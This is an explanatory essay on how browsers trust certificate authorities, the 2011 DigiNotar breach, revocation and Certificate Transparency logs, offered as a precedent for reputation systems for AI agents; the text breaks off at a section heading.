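# Certificate authorities and Certificate Transparency as a precedent for the reputation of AI agents

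## How a browser decides which websites to trust

A certificate authority (CA) is an organisation that vouches for the identity of websites by signing certificates, which are short digital statements that a given public key belongs to a given domain name. A browser accepts certificates from CAs on a list kept by its own maker or by the maker of the operating system. A CA that fails can be removed from the list, which leaves it with little to sell. *Non-governmental Governance of Trust on the Internet* (Grindal, Mueller and Srivastava, 2024) dates the system to about 1996 and finds that private companies have run it since then with little state involvement. Designers of registries and logs for AI agents (AI systems that act for a user or a company, for example by buying, negotiating or running code) face a related problem. Strangers must rely on a party they cannot inspect, and somebody has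 to decide what happens when that party misbehaves.

### From the site to the root

When an address begins with "https", the browser encrypts its traffic with the site. To do that, it needs the site's public key, which anyone may know, while the site keeps the matching private key secret. But anyone can publish a key and claim that it belongs to a bank. An attacker who controls a café's wireless network could give the browser his own key, read the user's password, and forward the traffic to the real bank so that nobody notices.

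The certificate is meant to prevent this. When the browser connects, the site's server sends a certificate that contains the domain name, the public key, start and end dates, and a CA's signature. The browser then checks that the name matches the one the user asked for, that today's date falls between the start and end dates, and that the signature is genuine (Durumeric, Kasten and colleagues, 2013, *Analysis of the HTTPS Certificate Ecosystem*). If all three checks pass, the browser uses the public key to agree on a shared secret with the server, and the rest of the session is encrypted. Otherwise, the browser shows the user a warning page.

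A browser needs the signer's public key to check a signature, so it also has to decide whether to trust that key. It does this by following a chain of certificates. A website that gets its certificate from Let's Encrypt, a non-profit CA that issues certificates for free, normally presents a chain in which a key called YR1 signed the site's certificate, Root YR signed YR1's, and ISRG Root X1 signed Root YR's. The certificates between the site's and the root's are called intermediates, and a CA uses them to authorise other keys to issue certificates. Intermediates let a CA keep its root key offline, where intruders can't reach it, and delegate signing to other organisations. The chain ends at ISRG Root X1, which has no key above it and signed its own certificate.

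The browser trusts the last key because it is in a root store, a browser's or operating system's list of trusted CA root keys. According to *Certificate Root Stores* (2021), Mozilla keeps one for Firefox, while Safari and Edge use those that Apple and Microsoft build into their operating systems. Google has one for Android and a newer one for Chrome. Each store has a root program, which consists of the team that decides what goes in and the rules it applies. In *New Lists of Mozilla Root CAs*, Wilson (2025) counted 144 root certificates that Mozilla trusts for websites. The number of organisations is smaller because one CA can own several roots. A practitioner's blog post, Unmitigated Risk's *TOFU and the Web*, puts it at about 89 and attributes 99% of the certificates in use to the top five.

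### What a CA checks before it signs

Before issuing an ordinary certificate, a CA checks only that the applicant controls the domain, a step known as domain validation. It does not check whether the applicant is honest, so a fraudster who registers a look-alike of a bank's address can get a valid certificate for it.

The CA/Browser Forum's *Latest Baseline Requirements* lists the permitted methods. The Forum is a voluntary group of CAs and makers of browsers and similar software, and its first Baseline Requirements took effect in July 2012. By their own terms, the requirements do not bind CAs until the software makers adopt and enforce them, as Google does through its *Chrome Root Program Policy, Version 1.8* (2026).

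Typically, the CA gives the applicant a random value to place in the domain's DNS records (the public directory entries that tell computers where to find the domain). The CA then looks up the value, which only someone who can edit those records could have put there. Alternatively, the applicant can put the value in a file at a fixed location on the website. CAs may still email the value to an address such as admin@ or webmaster@ the domain, but the rules have discouraged this since March 2026 and will forbid it from March 2028.

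A CA checks a domain over the public internet, so an attacker who diverts the site's traffic can answer the CA's query. CAs must therefore repeat the check from remote locations at least 500 kilometres apart. The check can still pass if one location out of two to five fails to confirm the result, or up to two out of six or more. Results can also become outdated because domains change hands. A CA may currently reuse a domain check for up to 200 days, and a certificate may last equally long. By March 2029, these limits will fall to 10 days for the check and 47 days for the certificate.

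None of this physically restrains a CA, because whoever holds the signing key can sign without checking anything. Between February 2024 and August 2025, Fina CA issued twelve certificates for 1.1.1.1, the address of a public service that Cloudflare runs to translate domain names, without asking Cloudflare. Fina CA said they were internal tests that went wrong, and Cloudflare's *Addressing the unauthorized issuance of multiple TLS certificates for 1.1.1.1* (2025) reports no evidence that anyone exploited them. They are still a clear case of misissuance, which means issuing a certificate that the owner of the name did not authorise or that breaks the issuing rules.

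### Who pays and who bears the harm

The site owner is the CA's customer. Owners buy certificates or get them free from Let's Encrypt, which, according to Grindal and colleagues, now issues most domain-validated certificates. The CA hires an auditor to examine its practices and write a report for the root programs. Browser makers earn their money elsewhere, but they have a large stake in public confidence in the web. Users pay none of these parties for the certificate and have usually never heard of the CA.

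A bad certificate harms users. If a CA issues one to an attacker, the attacker can steal passwords from visitors to the imitated site, which may never have dealt with that CA. Grindal and colleagues treat this as an externality, a harm that falls on people outside the transaction. The market does little to correct it, because site owners want a certificate that arrives quickly, costs little and works in every browser, and a careless CA can supply that as well as a careful one. Durumeric and colleagues pointed out that a certificate for google.com from a German university would be technically as valid as one from Google, provided both held a trusted signing certificate. Auditors are not well placed to press CAs to be more careful either, since the CAs are their clients. That leaves the browser maker as the only party with both a motive to protect users and the means to do it.

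Grindal and colleagues cite Specter's argument that users cannot in practice protect themselves by removing the CAs they distrust, because they cannot tell which intermediate CAs and websites depend on a given root.

### Why the weakest CA sets the level for everyone

With few exceptions, a CA in the root store can sign for any domain. Durumeric and colleagues found 1,832 CA certificates held by 683 organisations, and only seven of those certificates restricted the names they could cover. They concluded that the system was "only as secure as the weakest CA". A bank therefore can't protect itself from a weak CA by choosing an excellent one. It can publish a DNS record that lists the CAs allowed to issue for its domain, and the Baseline Requirements have required CAs to check these records since September 2017, but a record doesn't stop a CA that breaks the rules or an intruder who controls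 a CA's systems.

To attack someone with a false certificate, an attacker also needs the matching private key and a position from which to intercept the victim's traffic, and the victim's software must trust the CA that issued the certificate. Attackers have met all these conditions in practice. *Keeping Authorities "Honest or Bust" with Decentralized Witness Cosigning* (2015) cites DigiNotar, the Dutch CA that intruders broke into in 2011, and Comodo as cases in which hackers went on to impersonate popular websites.

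A small calculation shows how the risk adds up. Suppose there are 150 CAs, and each has a 0.1% chance per year of falling to an attacker. A single CA gets through the year with probability 0.999. If the failures are independent, all 150 do so with probability 0.999^150, or about 0.86. The chance that at least one falls is therefore

1 − 0.999^150 ≈ 0.14,

or 14% in a year, and about 78% over ten years. The 0.1% is an invented figure. Nor are real failures independent, since CAs share software and enemies; for the same individual risks, that would make a year with some failure less likely and a year with several more likely.

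The model is more useful for comparisons. If one of the 150 CAs is careless and has a yearly risk of 5%, the total risk rises from 14% to 18%. The increase is the same whether that CA serves half the web or forty websites. *The Size of the CA Is Not the Size of the Risk*, from the industry podcast Root Causes, makes this point in general terms. Writing about the Fina case, the blog Unmitigated Risk concluded that an attacker doesn't need to break a major CA while a small one with poor controls remains widely trusted somewhere. With the blog's count of 89 organisations, the model gives a total risk of 8.5% a year, and with only the five largest it gives 0.5%.

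On security grounds alone, that is probably a strong case for expelling nearly every CA. But the web would then depend on five companies, each very hard to expel. Removing a large CA is much more disruptive than removing a small one, even though size is a poor guide to the danger a CA poses. Durumeric and colleagues found a single intermediate certificate whose compromise would have forced 26% of HTTPS websites to get new certificates immediately.

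### Revocation, and why browsers took it over

A CA sometimes has to revoke a certificate, or cancel it before it expires, because a thief has copied the site's private key or the CA has discovered that the certificate was wrongly issued. Informing browsers of the revocation is the hard part. CAs originally did this in two ways: they published certificate revocation lists (CRLs), and they ran servers that a browser could query about one certificate at a time through the Online Certificate Status Protocol (OCSP).

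Asking the CA whether a certificate has been revoked works badly, as ImperialViolet's *Revocation checking and Chrome's CRL* (2012) explained on behalf of Google's browser. The browser cannot always reach the CA. A hotel network, for instance, may block everything except its own login page, which needs a certificate. If browsers insisted on an answer, such pages would stop working, and an outage at a CA could take down its customers' sites. So browsers carried on when the query failed, a policy known as soft-fail. But an attacker who can intercept the connection to the site can usually block the query too, which is why the post compared the check to a seat belt that snaps in a crash. The check was also slow, with a median of about 300 milliseconds and a mean of nearly a second, and it revealed to the CA which sites a person was visiting.

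Google instead collected revocations itself and pushed them to every copy of Chrome in a list called CRLSets. Mozilla followed in 2015 with OneCRL for Firefox, which at first covered only intermediate certificates. Mozilla's *Revoking Intermediate Certificates* (2015) explains that, until then, an emergency revocation required Mozilla to release a new version of the browser and wait for people to install it and restart. Pushed lists take effect without a restart, and they are harder to defeat because an attacker has to keep blocking updates from the moment of the revocation.

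Mozilla's *CRLite* estimates that recent CRLSets hold only about 35,000 of four million revocations, or roughly 1%. ImperialViolet had defended a short list, arguing that the vast majority of revocations are administrative, such as when a website closes down. Mozilla disagrees because about half of all revocations carry no stated reason and some of those probably involve security problems, so a browser cannot tell which ones it can safely skip. Mozilla's argument seems stronger now that the technical obstacle is gone. Since version 137, in 2025, desktop Firefox has downloaded a compressed record of every revoked certificate that appears in the public certificate logs, at about 300 kilobytes a day. CAs have to supply the data for this record. Let's Encrypt (2022) reported that Apple and Mozilla were requiring CAs to publish complete revocation lists from October of that year.

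The change also shifted power from CAs to browser makers. A CA still declares a certificate revoked, but the browser maker largely decides whether the declaration has any effect. Chromium's *CRLSets* describes the list as Chrome's main tool for blocking certificates quickly in an emergency, and says the process for compiling it is not public.

### Record, judgement and sanction

A reputation system needs a record of what its members did, someone to judge that record, and a sanction that lets others refuse to deal with a member who fails. In the certificate system, the root programs judge CAs and can sanction one by distrusting it, which means they stop accepting its certificates, either at once or from a set date. For a long time, the record was missing. In 2013 there was no public list of website certificates, or even of the organisations able to sign them, so Durumeric and colleagues had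 to scan the internet's address space 110 times over 14 months to assemble one.

The events since 2011 bear on three questions that any such system has to answer. How did misconduct come to light, given that victims can't tell a false certificate from a true one? How did browser makers punish a member too large to drop? And who holds the exclusion power, the practical ability to make others stop dealing with a member?

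## 2011: the DigiNotar break-in and how it was noticed

In March 2011, intruders broke into two Italian companies that checked applicants on behalf of Comodo, one of the largest CAs. They used this access to obtain nine certificates for Google, Microsoft, Skype and Yahoo, among others, according to IEEE Spectrum's *DigiNotar Certificate Authority Breach Crashes e-Government in the Netherlands*. Comodo caught the fraud and reported it at once, and Mozilla worked with the company to block the certificates (Mozilla, 2011). Comodo stayed in business. Three months later an intruder broke into DigiNotar, a much smaller Dutch CA, and this time blocking individual certificates was not enough.

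DigiNotar began in 1998 as a collaboration of notaries, and by 2011 it belonged to the security company VASCO. It sold certificates for websites, for electronic signatures with the legal force of handwritten ones, and for PKIoverheid, the Dutch government's certificate programme. Most of what the public knows about the break-in comes from Fox-IT, a Dutch security company that DigiNotar hired on 30 August 2011. Fox-IT's interim report, *DigiNotar Certificate Authority breach "Operation Black Tulip"* (Prins, 2011), appeared within a week, and its final report, *Black Tulip* (Hoogstraaten, Prins and colleagues, 2012), followed a year later.

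### From a web server to the signing keys

DigiNotar's signing servers had good physical security. To reach them, an employee had to get through several electronic doors, scan a hand and enter a PIN. Network security was much weaker. On 17 June 2011, the intruder took over two public web servers that ran an outdated program with known security holes. A file on one of them contained the password to a database server in the office network, and from there the intruder moved further into the network. The signing servers had no direct connection to the internet, so the intruder relayed traffic through machines already under their control and reached the first signing server on 1 July. All the signing servers belonged to one Windows domain, and Prins found that a single username and password opened all of them and that the password was weak enough to crack by brute force.

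The private keys were stored in a separate hardware device, and an employee had to insert a smartcard and enter a PIN before the device would sign with a given key. But many of DigiNotar's servers signed revocation lists automatically, which required the keys to be active. The intruder could therefore use the device to sign without stealing a key. DigiNotar had no records of when its staff had inserted the cards.

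The intruder's first attempts, on 2 July, failed. The first to succeed, on 10 July, produced a certificate valid for every address ending in .google.com, and by midnight there were 283 rogue certificates. Two batches of 124 followed on 18 and 20 July, bringing the known total to 531. DigiNotar said the last batch was a copy of the previous one and that it had already taken steps to keep it from getting out.

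These 531 certificates carried 53 different names. Forty-six were domain names, including those of Facebook, Twitter, Skype, Yahoo's login page, Microsoft's update service, the Tor anonymity network, the CIA, MI6 and Mossad. The other seven were names of CAs, such as VeriSign and Comodo, but Prins thought these were ordinary website certificates, which could not be used to issue others. Domain names appeared on 344 of the certificates, and IEEE Spectrum mistakenly reported this figure as the number of domain names.

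### What DigiNotar found and what it missed

DigiNotar noticed the problem on 19 July through an automatic daily test that compared the certificates its servers had issued with its administrative records. The test had stopped working, and when it ran again that day it showed a mismatch. The timeline in Prins's interim report gives the date as 19 June, which must be a slip, since no rogue certificate existed then and both reports give July elsewhere.

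Staff revoked 128 certificates immediately, 129 more on 21 July and another 75 on 27 July. They brought in an outside security firm, which found that the intruder had taken over two of the signing servers. On 28 July staff discovered that someone at an Iranian address had checked the validity of a rogue certificate. Even so, by the end of the month the company believed it had contained the incident, and it told neither the public nor the browser makers.

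The 332 revocations missed the most important certificate, another one for .google.com addresses that the intruder had issued on the evening of 10 July. Its serial number appeared only in a database file that somebody had since deleted, and Fox-IT recovered the file only after the certificate had become public.

### How revocation checks revealed the number of victims

From 4 August, someone used this certificate to impersonate Google to people in Iran on a large scale. Hoogstraaten and colleagues think the attacker most likely did this by flooding DNS servers with forged answers, which those servers stored and passed on to users until the answers expired. That would explain why the traffic rose in bursts and fell suddenly, and why the attack also caught people using foreign VPNs. The victims' browsers then connected to a fake Google site, where the attacker could collect passwords, emails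 and login cookies. With access to a person's email, the attacker could also reset that person's passwords for other services.

The OCSP queries that victims' browsers sent to DigiNotar showed the scale of the attack. DigiNotar's server recorded the certificate's serial number, the time and the sender's IP address for each query. Once the serial number of the Google certificate was public, Fox-IT could search the records for it. The server had answered "good" for that certificate 654,313 times, to 298,140 different addresses. About 95% of the queries came from Iran, and a sample of the rest came mainly from VPNs, proxies and Tor exit points. Prins had earlier put the Iranian share of addresses at over 99%.

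The number of people affected could be higher or lower than 298,140, because several users can share one address and one user can have several. Some older browsers, such as Internet Explorer 6, sent no OCSP queries. *Operation Black Tulip*, an analysis by the European Union's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, adds that attackers could have blocked or faked queries. ENISA also wrote that the eavesdropping had lasted almost two months, but the final Fox-IT report points to less than four weeks of mass interception, from 4 to 29 August.

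The check gave no protection in this case because DigiNotar's server answered "good" about any certificate it did not know to be revoked, which was standard practice at the time. ENISA recommended that browsers warn users clearly when a CA fails to answer or does not confirm that a certificate is valid. Such a warning would not have helped the Iranian users, because their browsers received the answer "good".

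DigiNotar had the evidence of the attack on its server for more than three weeks. If its staff had compared the serial numbers in the queries it received with their list of issued certificates, they would have seen that hundreds of thousands of queries, nearly all from Iran, were about a certificate that was not on the list. Hoogstraaten and colleagues recommend that other CAs make this comparison.

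### The warning in Chrome

The attack came to light because Google's browser, Chrome, had an unusual feature called pinning, which used a built-in list of the keys allowed for Google's own sites. The rogue certificate passed Chrome's ordinary checks because DigiNotar's root was in the root stores, but it failed the additional check against this list. Chrome blocked the page and displayed a warning.

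On 28 August, a customer of the Iranian internet provider ParsOnline posted the warning on a Google support forum and asked about it. Other users soon reported the same thing. Germany's government computer emergency team alerted its Dutch counterpart, which contacted DigiNotar on 29 August. DigiNotar revoked the certificate that evening, 50 days after the intruder issued it.

Discovery depended partly on the luck that Google made both the browser and the sites under attack, so it knew which keys to expect and could list them in Chrome. It also depended on the victims using Chrome. A reader who commented under Google's *An update on attempted man-in-the-middle attacks* (2011) complained that Google Talk, the company's chat program, had given no alert when he signed in. His comment does not establish that anyone intercepted his session, but it illustrates that a list of keys inside one program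 protects only the users of that program.

Sites without such a list had no equivalent protection. If the attacker had used the rogue certificate for Yahoo's login page, an ordinary browser would have accepted it, and users would have seen no warning to post about. There are signs of smaller attacks that nobody noticed. DigiNotar's records contain between one and 231 queries for each of eight other serial numbers that Fox-IT could not match to any certificate. These queries could come from targeted interception or from the attacker's own tests. The one attack that became public was very large and happened to target the company with the list, so it provides little evidence of how many others there were.

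### Why the whole CA had to go

A CA needs a certificate's serial number to revoke it. DigiNotar's logs recorded the name on each certificate but not the serial number, and they were stored on servers the intruder controlled. Hoogstraaten and colleagues found that the intruder had taken over all eight signing servers and that somebody had deleted or altered records on them. On one server, which issued certificates for the Dutch government, the log stopped for eight hours on the night the intruder was first active there.

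Investigators recovered 333 of the 531 rogue certificates. DigiNotar had already revoked 332 of these, and a user had posted the remaining one, the Google certificate, online. Investigators knew of the other 198 only from a log. They also found 236 serial numbers without a matching certificate. Many of these probably belonged to the missing 198, though software errors could account for some.

The figure of 531 is a minimum. Fox-IT recognised those certificates as rogue because DigiNotar had no legitimate reason to issue certificates for the CIA or Facebook. A rogue certificate for a Dutch law firm would have looked like the company's normal work. In September 2011, Prins had no indication that the attacker had issued more than 531. A year later, his team concluded that nobody could verify the total, because a clean log on these servers did not prove that nothing had happened.

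On 1 September, on Fox-IT's advice, DigiNotar changed its server to answer "revoked" for any certificate not on a list of good ones. Previously, it had answered "good" for any certificate not on a list of bad ones. The change deals with unknown serial numbers, but not with an attacker who blocks the query. The signing software might also have been able to produce a rogue certificate with the same serial number and dates as a genuine one, differing only in its key. The server would then have answered "good" for the forgery, and even certificates dated before the break-in were suspect.

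Fox-IT could clear only the part of the business that issued certificates for card payments in shops, because its smartcard had reportedly stayed in a vault throughout. For everything else, ENISA concluded that browser makers had to remove DigiNotar's root, because the company had no complete record of which certificates to revoke.

### Removal and the Dutch government's exemption

HKCERT's *DigiNotar CA security breach resulting in issuance of fake certificates*, a notice from Hong Kong's computer emergency team, lists updates that Google, Microsoft and Mozilla announced against DigiNotar's root. Mozilla announced its update on 29 August, the day after the forum post. Removing a root is not always enough, because another CA may have signed the same key, giving certificates signed with it a second route to a trusted root. Mozilla's *Additional protection against fraudulent DigiNotar certificates*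 (2011) announced an explicit block on 6 September to close that route.

The government certificates were harder to deal with because, although DigiNotar issued them, their chain ended at a root belonging to the Dutch state. The government's computer emergency team told Mozilla that DigiNotar issued them separately from its other certificates and that the intruder had not reached that part of the company. The government asked for an exemption, and Mozilla agreed.

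The decision met objections on Mozilla's bug tracker. One commenter thought it looked very bad and contradicted the removal of the root. Another disliked a note in the code attributing the exemption to a Dutch government request, because it implied that Mozilla had yielded to pressure, though he doubted it had. Mozilla replied that other browsers had reached the same result by technical means that needed no explicit exception, according to a copy of the discussion kept on Launchpad, a software project site.

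The exemption lasted only a few days. On 2 September, Fox-IT's early results showed that the intruder had also breached the server for government certificates. The same day, Mozilla's *DigiNotar Removal Follow Up* (2011) announced that the government had withdrawn its assurance after an audit and that Mozilla was ending the exemption. Fox-IT never found a rogue government certificate, but two of the unexplained serial numbers came from that server. Mozilla had relied on an assurance from a party that badly needed the certificates to keep working, and the assurance turned out to be wrong. The government deserves credit for correcting the mistake quickly, despite the considerable harm to itself.

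Dutch public services used these certificates for citizens' logins, vehicle registration and property registration, among other things. On 3 September, the government publicly withdrew its trust in DigiNotar, took over running the company and said it could not guarantee the security of its own websites. Press reports collected by IEEE Spectrum said the government told citizens to go back to pen and paper temporarily.

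VASCO had said on 30 August that it expected the breach to have minimal impact on DigiNotar's website certificate business. On 14 September, the Dutch telecommunications regulator ended DigiNotar's registration as an issuer of legally binding signatures, and on 20 September a court declared the company bankrupt. DigiNotar's remaining government certificates were not revoked until 28 September, and most of the others not until 1 November. The tax authority kept using some after that, with extra security measures, because it judged the remaining risk minimal. Browser makers could withdraw trust in DigiNotar within days, but organisations that had built its certificates into their own systems needed months to replace them.

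### Late reporting, audits and size

ENISA's main criticisms were that DigiNotar had not reported the break-in promptly, that it had neglected basic security, and that the design of the web made every user depend on the weakest CA. The failure to report promptly seems the most serious for the Iranian victims, because mass interception began 16 days after DigiNotar discovered the rogue certificates. If the company had warned browser makers in July, they could have removed its root before the attack started, even though nobody yet knew about the Google certificate. At the time, European law required only telecommunications providers to report security breaches.

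Audits had not prevented the neglect either. DigiNotar had passed yearly audits against the European standards for CAs and displayed the result on its website. Yet Prins found no antivirus software on the servers he examined, and no secure central logging. ENISA suggested that the audit schemes might need revision.

The contrast with Comodo is harder to interpret, because Comodo was both more cooperative and far larger than DigiNotar. Mozilla explained that Comodo had contained its problem and reported it immediately, whereas DigiNotar had done neither. That is a good reason to treat them differently, and Comodo's nine known certificates were much easier to block than DigiNotar's unknown number. But ENISA put Comodo's market share at roughly a quarter, and noted that one could argue CAs of that size were "too large to fail". The two cases therefore don't show what browser makers would have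 done with a large CA that had behaved like DigiNotar.

A person who said he had carried out both the Comodo and DigiNotar attacks soon claimed to have broken into four other CAs, including GlobalSign. Fox-IT found a Persian phrase in a script on a DigiNotar server that investigators had also found after the Comodo breach, which lends some support to his claim to both attacks. GlobalSign stopped issuing certificates, investigated itself and resumed. Mozilla asked all 54 CAs in its program to check for intrusions and report back by 16 September. Browser makers had to rely on what each CA found in its own records. Public certificate logs were later designed to remove this weakness by placing a copy of the record outside the CA.

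## 2011 to 2014: how public certificate logs work

DigiNotar's records could not establish which certificates the intruder had issued, and nobody outside the company had a copy. Engineers had several ideas for catching a false certificate without relying on the CA's own account. *SoK* (Clark and van Oorschot, 2013) surveyed them as part of a wider study of HTTPS security, and *Certificate Transparency* (Laurie, 2014) explained why Google had rejected most of them in favour of public logs. Laurie was defending his own work, since he helped design those logs. Clark and van Oorschot, who had no such stake, discuss logs only briefly and don't score them alongside the other remedies, so the case for logs over the alternatives rests mainly on Laurie's reasoning.

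### Pinning, network notaries and keys in DNS

Chrome's pinning had exposed the DigiNotar attack, and Google added other companies' sites to the built-in list of keys on request. Laurie thought this could not scale to the whole web, and that it made Google one more party that everyone had to trust.

Other versions let each site set its own pins. Under a proposal called HPKP, the site sends the browser a set of public keys, and the browser requires one of them on later connections for a stated period. The browser must first receive the pins over a connection that isn't under attack, so new visitors get no protection. If the site loses its keys, returning visitors can't reach it until the pins expire. A shorter period limits that outage but also shortens the protection. Certificate Patrol, a Firefox extension, needed no help from sites because it stored the certificates a user had already seen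 and displayed any changes. But sites routinely replace certificates, and the user had to work out whether a change was an attack.

Another approach is to ask observers elsewhere on the internet whether they see the same key. In *Perspectives*, Wendlandt, Andersen and Perrig (2008) proposed a group of "notary" servers that contact a site from several points on the network and keep a history of its keys. An attacker who controls only the traffic near the victim cannot fool a notary in another country. Perspectives would probably have exposed the interception in Iran, since notaries abroad would have seen Google's real key. Convergence, a later Firefox extension, generalized the idea and could also collect opinions, such as which CAs deserve trust.

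Notaries fail if the attacker sits close to the site's own server, because then everyone sees the same false certificate. They also have trouble telling an attack from an ordinary certificate replacement, or from a large site that uses several certificates at once. And the browser has to query them while the user waits, which brings back OCSP's problems of delay, failure on restrictive networks, and disclosure of the sites a person visits. Clark and van Oorschot note that one variant, DoubleCheck, solved the privacy problem by sending its probes through Tor. Google ran a similar service, the SSL Certificate Catalog, but stopped supporting it after starting work on logs.

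DANE (DNS-based Authentication of Named Entities) could remove the need for a CA. The site owner publishes the site's key in DNS, and DNSSEC signatures let the browser check that nobody has altered the record. If a CA only checks a DNS record before issuing a certificate, the browser might as well check the record itself. DANE would also limit the damage from a failure, because the registry that runs .nl cannot sign records for .com, whereas almost any CA can sign for any domain.

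Laurie had practical objections to DANE. Few domains used DNSSEC, and experiments indicated that at least 4% of clients could not receive its records, partly because of faulty routers and hotel login pages. DANE also moves trust from CAs to domain registries and registrars, whose security record he considered worse. And DNS does not guarantee that everyone receives the same answer, so an attacker could show false records to victims and genuine ones to anyone investigating.

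Laurie judged each remedy by whether Chrome could deploy it. A remedy had to allow gradual adoption, work for every site, add almost no delay, avoid creating a new trusted party, and require no decisions from users. He concluded that only public logs met all these conditions. Pins and notaries protect a user at the moment of connection, but logs are also useful to people who aren't under attack, because a domain owner can find a false certificate before anyone has used it.

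### From the CA's draft to the browser's check

*Certificate Transparency* (Laurie, Langley and Kasper, 2013) specified how the logs should work. It is usually known as RFC 6962, its number in the series published by the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes many of the internet's technical standards. The first draft (Laurie, Langley and Kasper, 2012) appeared about a year after DigiNotar's collapse.

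Before issuing a certificate, the CA drafts it and adds a marker that makes browsers reject the draft. The CA signs this draft, known as a precertificate, and sends it to one or more logs. The log's receipt has to go inside the final certificate, so the log must receive the contents before the CA can finish. Laurie and colleagues treat the CA's signature as a binding statement of intent to issue the certificate, so misissuing a precertificate counts as misissuing the certificate itself.

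Anyone may submit a certificate to a log, but they must include the intermediate certificates that link it to a root on the log's published list. The log checks the signatures in this chain and stores the whole chain. This keeps out spam and identifies the CA behind every entry. The log does not check whether the domain's owner asked for the certificate.

The log immediately returns a signed certificate timestamp (SCT), which contains the log's identity, the time in milliseconds, and a signature covering the time and the certificate's contents. The SCT is a promise to add the certificate to the public record within a fixed period, called the maximum merge delay. The CA removes the marker, inserts the SCTs it has collected, signs the final certificate and delivers it to the site. Existing web servers can use these certificates without changes. A server can also send SCTs separately, so site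 owners can log certificates themselves.

The log periodically adds new entries to its record and computes a short value that summarises every entry in the record. It signs this value together with the time and the number of entries to produce a signed tree head. Anyone can request the latest signed tree head, which must not be older than the maximum merge delay.

When a user visits the site, the browser makes its usual checks and also verifies the SCT, using a list of the logs' public keys. Under RFC 6962, it must refuse a certificate that has no valid SCT. The scheme depends on this refusal, because it means that a certificate a CA keeps out of the logs won't work. In 2013 the refusal was still only planned. According to Laurie, Chrome planned to begin in January 2015 with "extended validation" certificates, for which the CA also checks the organisation's legal identity, and CAs accounting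 for more than 94% of certificates had agreed to include SCTs in them. Browsers later extended the requirement to ordinary certificates.

Monitors are the services and people who read the logs. A monitor downloads every entry, recomputes the summary value and compares it with the signed tree head. It then looks for certificates issued for the domain names it is watching. A bank's monitor, for example, might compare each new certificate for the bank's domains with a list of those the bank has ordered. Anyone can do this for their own domains, whereas in 2011 Google could do it for its sites only because it also made a browser.

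If this design had been in place when DigiNotar was breached, an unlogged certificate for Google would have failed in every browser that required SCTs. The intruder could easily have obtained SCTs, because the captured servers could sign precertificates as well as certificates, but the certificate would then have been public within a day or two of 10 July, more than three weeks before the mass interception began. Investigators would also have had copies of the logged certificates, including their serial numbers, on machines the intruder didn't control. All this assumes that Google was watching the logs and that somebody acted on the alarm.

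### Why browsers accept a promise

Google originally planned for each certificate to carry proof that it was already in the log, which would have been stronger than an SCT. Laurie explains that this plan created a conflict between keeping a log consistent and keeping it available. To survive failures, a log needs copies in several places, and those copies must agree on the order of entries before the log can prove that a new entry is included. Reaching agreement is usually quick, but during an outage it could take hours or even days, and CAs refused to accept such delays in issuing certificates.

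A signature takes less than a millisecond to generate, so the log can issue an SCT almost as soon as it has safely stored the submission. As a result, a certificate can work in browsers before anyone can find it in the log. Laurie also mentions a slower option, in which the log would return proof that monitors had already seen the certificate and had time to object. This would have come much closer to preventing misissuance, but it was rejected for commercial convenience. CAs already make applicants wait briefly in other ways, so an intermediate design with similarly short delays might have been tolerable.

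The length of the merge delay was another compromise. Monitors want it short, because a dishonest operator would presumably delay a rogue entry for as long as the rules permit, while log operators want time to recover from faults. In 2014 Laurie expected the delay to be at least several hours and perhaps a couple of days.

Requiring SCTs from several logs reduces the risk from a dishonest log. Google was then considering a minimum of two per certificate, rising to five for certificates lasting more than 39 months. An attacker who wants to hide a certificate must control the CA and every log whose SCT it carries. Extra logs also protect the site, because browsers stop accepting SCTs from a log they no longer trust, and a certificate with SCTs from only that log would stop working.

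### Proving that a certificate is in the log

A log arranges its entries in a Merkle tree, which summarises a long list in one short value. The tree uses SHA-256, a hash function that turns an input of any length into 32 bytes. Changing one character of the input gives a completely different output, and nobody knows a practical way to find two inputs with the same output.

Every entry has a leaf hash:

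leaf = SHA-256(0x00 || entry)

The log hashes the leaves in pairs, then hashes the results in pairs, and continues until a single value remains:

node = SHA-256(0x01 || left || right)

The final value is the root hash, which is unrelated to a CA's root key. The symbol || joins values end to end, and the single bytes 0x00 and 0x01 distinguish leaves from interior nodes. Without these bytes, an attacker could join two hashes from inside the tree, present the 64 bytes as a log entry, and produce a valid proof that this fake entry was in the log.

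With eight entries, d0 to d7, the tree looks like this:

```
                    root
              /              \
          h0123              h4567
         /     \            /     \
       h01     h23        h45     h67
      /   \   /   \      /   \   /   \
     h0   h1 h2   h3    h4   h5 h6   h7
```

Suppose an auditor has the sixth entry, d5, and the signed tree head, and wants to know whether d5 is in the log. The log sends an inclusion proof consisting of three hashes: h4, h67 and h0123. The auditor computes:

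h5 = SHA-256(0x00 || d5)

h45 = SHA-256(0x01 || h4 || h5)

h4567 = SHA-256(0x01 || h45 || h67)

root = SHA-256(0x01 || h0123 || h4567)

If the last value equals the root hash in the signed tree head, d5 is in the tree. The auditor can check this without seeing the other seven certificates. To fake the proof for a missing entry, the log's operator would have to find different inputs that lead to the same root hash, and SHA-256 makes that infeasible.

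The proof takes one hash for each level of the tree above the leaves. Eight entries need three levels because 2³ = 8, and n entries need at most log₂ n, rounded up. For a log of two billion entries, 30 levels are too few, since 2³⁰ is about 1.07 billion, but 31 are enough, since 2³¹ is about 2.15 billion. An inclusion proof therefore needs at most

31 × 32 bytes = 992 bytes,

which is less than a kilobyte. A plain list of the leaf hashes would take 64 gigabytes. If the log doubles in size, the proof grows by only 32 bytes.

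### Proving that nobody has rewritten the log

An inclusion proof concerns one version of the log, while a consistency proof shows that a newer version contains everything in an older one, unchanged and in the same order.

Suppose a monitor kept the tree head from when the log held six entries, d0 to d5. Its root hash was:

old root = SHA-256(0x01 || h0123 || h45)

The log now has eight entries, and it sends the monitor h0123, h45 and h67. The monitor combines h0123 with h45 and checks that the result equals the old root. It then computes the new root from the same hashes and the one addition:

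h4567 = SHA-256(0x01 || h45 || h67)

new root = SHA-256(0x01 || h0123 || h4567)

If both results match the signed tree heads, the first six entries are the same in both versions, because the same h0123 and h45 produced both roots. If somebody had deleted d2 or replaced it with another certificate, h0123 would be different in the new tree, and no set of hashes could pass both checks.

Sometimes the proof is even shorter. If the log grows from four entries to eight, the monitor already holds the old root, h0123, so the log only has to send h4567. Laurie and colleagues put the proof's maximum length at one hash more than the maximum for an inclusion proof, which comes to 32 hashes, or 1,024 bytes, for two billion entries.

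An intruder who took over a log could still erase entries from its disks, as somebody did on DigiNotar's servers, but anyone with an earlier tree head would find that the log could no longer prove consistency with it. The proofs reveal tampering but don't recover the deleted entries, so it helps that many monitors keep complete copies.

### What a log leaves to other people

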